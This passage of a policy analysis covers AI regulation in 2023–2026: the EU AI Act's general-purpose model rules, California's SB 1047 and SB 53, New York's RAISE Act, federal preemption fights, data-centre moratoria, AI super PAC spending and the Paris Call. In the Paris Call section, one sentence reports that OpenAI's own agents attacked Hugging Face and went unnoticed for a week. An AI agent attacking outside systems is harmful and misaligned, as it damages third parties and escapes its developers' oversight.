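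AI Now took the same position in April 2023, in a policy brief arguing that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and belonged in the Act. Timnit Gebru helped to write it, two weeks after she and her co-authors had attacked the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The two camps had different reasons and do not seem to have coordinated, but members of the European Parliament would have heard the same request from both.

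In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's draft AI Act with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had lobbied against strict rules. The final Act kept binding duties but applied the heavier ones to only a few models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and summarise its training data. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test the model, reduce its dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

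ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to have started the work on these rules. National governments agreed a text that already covered general-purpose AI six days later. The Future of Life Institute had been among the first to raise the subject. Its efforts helped, and may have mattered more in 2021, when few others were interested. The rules also owe much to the Parliament and to the release of ChatGPT, which frightened many politicians into action.

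The EU has since delayed part of the Act. In June 2026 the Parliament approved changes meant to make compliance easier, along with a ban on apps that create fake nude images, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved the changes later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which cover hiring, credit and welfare, by sixteen months, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). The delay therefore mainly affected the ethics groups' part of the law. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only gained time.

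The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable as scheduled on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is a modest start, though no American federal agency had a comparable legal power to compel answers.

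Uuk also mentions that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Act's Scientific Panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and later at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Training people who later advise regulators may influence policy more slowly than lobbying does, but with longer-lasting effects.

### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means helping to draft and promote it. The economic campaign group Economic Security California Action, Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Google, Meta, OpenAI and some academics, including Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments.

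California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since a smaller system might be just as dangerous in a high-risk setting. Ethics groups had often made this point, but his argument would have been more persuasive if he had also proposed stricter rules for small systems. Instead, he asked Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues to lead an expert group, whose 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, follows this advice closely.

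New York's RAISE Act was similarly amended. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
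| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Safety groups were decisive in bringing SB 1047 before the legislature, since the bill would hardly have existed in that form without sponsors. They also helped with SB 53, but they were not the only influence. The veto of SB 1047 had embarrassed a governor who wanted to appear serious about AI, and his experts and Anthropic also shaped the compromise. Both states kept disclosure requirements but dropped the audits or the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

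Disclosure can still have consequences. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small charity, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework did not require the safeguards in that case. Before 2026 the charity could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, not the law, though a $1 million fine would be trivial for OpenAI.

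### Washington tries to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what the White House and federal agencies did next. In December 2025 President Trump tried to bypass Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and by making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which AI Now's directors had advised a few years earlier, proposed a statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's.

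The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, contested each step, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can override a state law. This seems right as a general rule, because that power belongs mainly to Congress. But a state can give in to pressure before a court rules, as Colorado appears to have done. Its 2024 law would have required impact assessments from private companies that used AI in important decisions. In May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were both suing, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The original had not yet taken effect.

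Most states were not deterred, and by June they were increasingly passing AI rules, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress did less. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, which proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

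The remaining proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte is now pursuing with Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mostly with transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep stronger ones.

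It can be hard to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal law required every developer with $100 million in revenue to report incidents within ten days. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but if it applied only to companies with $500 million in revenue, it would cover fewer developers. A court could reasonably find either law stronger. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which makes the federal floor more likely than the freeze on state laws. Ethics and safety groups have helped hold off a federal override, but so have state officials of both parties, who dislike losing their powers on any subject.

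### Data centres and AI Now's local strategy

AI Now published its guide to stopping data centres in April 2026. On 4 June the New York legislature passed a package of restrictions that included a one-year halt to permits for large new data centres (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work. On 14 July she signed an executive order that imposed the first statewide moratorium, for up to a year, while regulators write standards on energy, water and pollution. The order covers data centres of 50 megawatts or more (Hale, 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*).

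The order is weaker than it sounds. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the largest data centres had not been coming to New York anyway. In Maine, where a struggling mill town wanted a proposed data centre, the governor vetoed a similar measure. Legislators and environmental groups kept pressing for the fuller New York bill after the order (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Hochul by 2 December.

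New York legislators had proposed a moratorium early in 2026, before AI Now's guide came out, and Hochul justified hers by citing electricity bills, water and noise. The institute helped at most, by testifying, supplying arguments and giving Mayor Mamdani a platform to back a wider moratorium. Still, its judgement about where to campaign looks good. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The subject had hardly featured in earlier elections.

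The results are a poorer guide to what voters think of AI safety. Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute claimed that voters had rebuked candidates who took Silicon Valley's money. But most Republicans with support from either of the rival AI campaign networks lost, including those backed by the network that wants stricter rules. A bad year for Republicans explains these losses better than voters' views on AI do.

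### Who spends more, and who gets the meetings?

Much of the election money came through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that its network set out to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic.

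The two networks backed opposite sides in the June primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total spent on the race slightly lower, at about two-fifths of everything the networks spent in primaries. Leading the Future may have frightened some legislators by helping to defeat Bores, but it did not get a friendlier representative. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

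US law bars charities such as AI Now from supporting candidates, so the better-funded part of this campaign for regulation was largely backed by one AI company, Anthropic. Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that it not be spent on elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The figures below cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

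| Who | When | Amount | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies and their associations in Brussels | Per year, as of 2025 | €151 million | Lobbying on all digital policy |
| AI super PACs on both sides | 2026 elections | $79 million | 68 House and Senate seats |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $40 million | Advocacy through Public First's nonprofit |
| Meta | 2024 | $24 million | US federal lobbying on all subjects |
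| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $5.8 million | Media and outreach |

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated the Brussels figure from lobbying declarations. Its *Byte by Byte* (2023) also found that 84 of senior Commission officials' 97 meetings about AI that year were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. In Washington, the consumer group Public Citizen counted 3,410 people who lobbied on AI in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before, and found that companies and their associations had hired 85 per cent of them. Both groups are critical of corporate influence, but they used public records.

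More meetings do not guarantee better results. Industry had 84 of those 97 meetings in 2023, yet that December EU negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, and slightly fewer mentioned direct advocacy. A count of meetings would miss most of this, and would also miss occasions when a small organisation sets the agenda, as the Future of Life Institute did in Brussels in 2021.

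### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. That month The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

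In an earlier pledge, made in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several missed the deadline, but having a fixed date let anyone see which ones, and by the end of 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nobody will be able to list which companies have kept to the Paris Call, because a company that refuses an outside test can say that testing was not appropriate.

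The shared alerts could be more useful. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a warning from another developer might shorten such a delay. But SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require the largest developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, so the Call adds most when a signatory tells its competitors something that the law doesn't require it to disclose.

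Safety groups had asked for international agreements for years, but they wanted binding ones, and their influence on this text looks incidental. In October, AI Now had objected to a similar pledge, a proposed declaration on AI for the COP31 climate summit that let signatories choose their own steps. "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," Alli Finn said, according to AI Now's press summaries.
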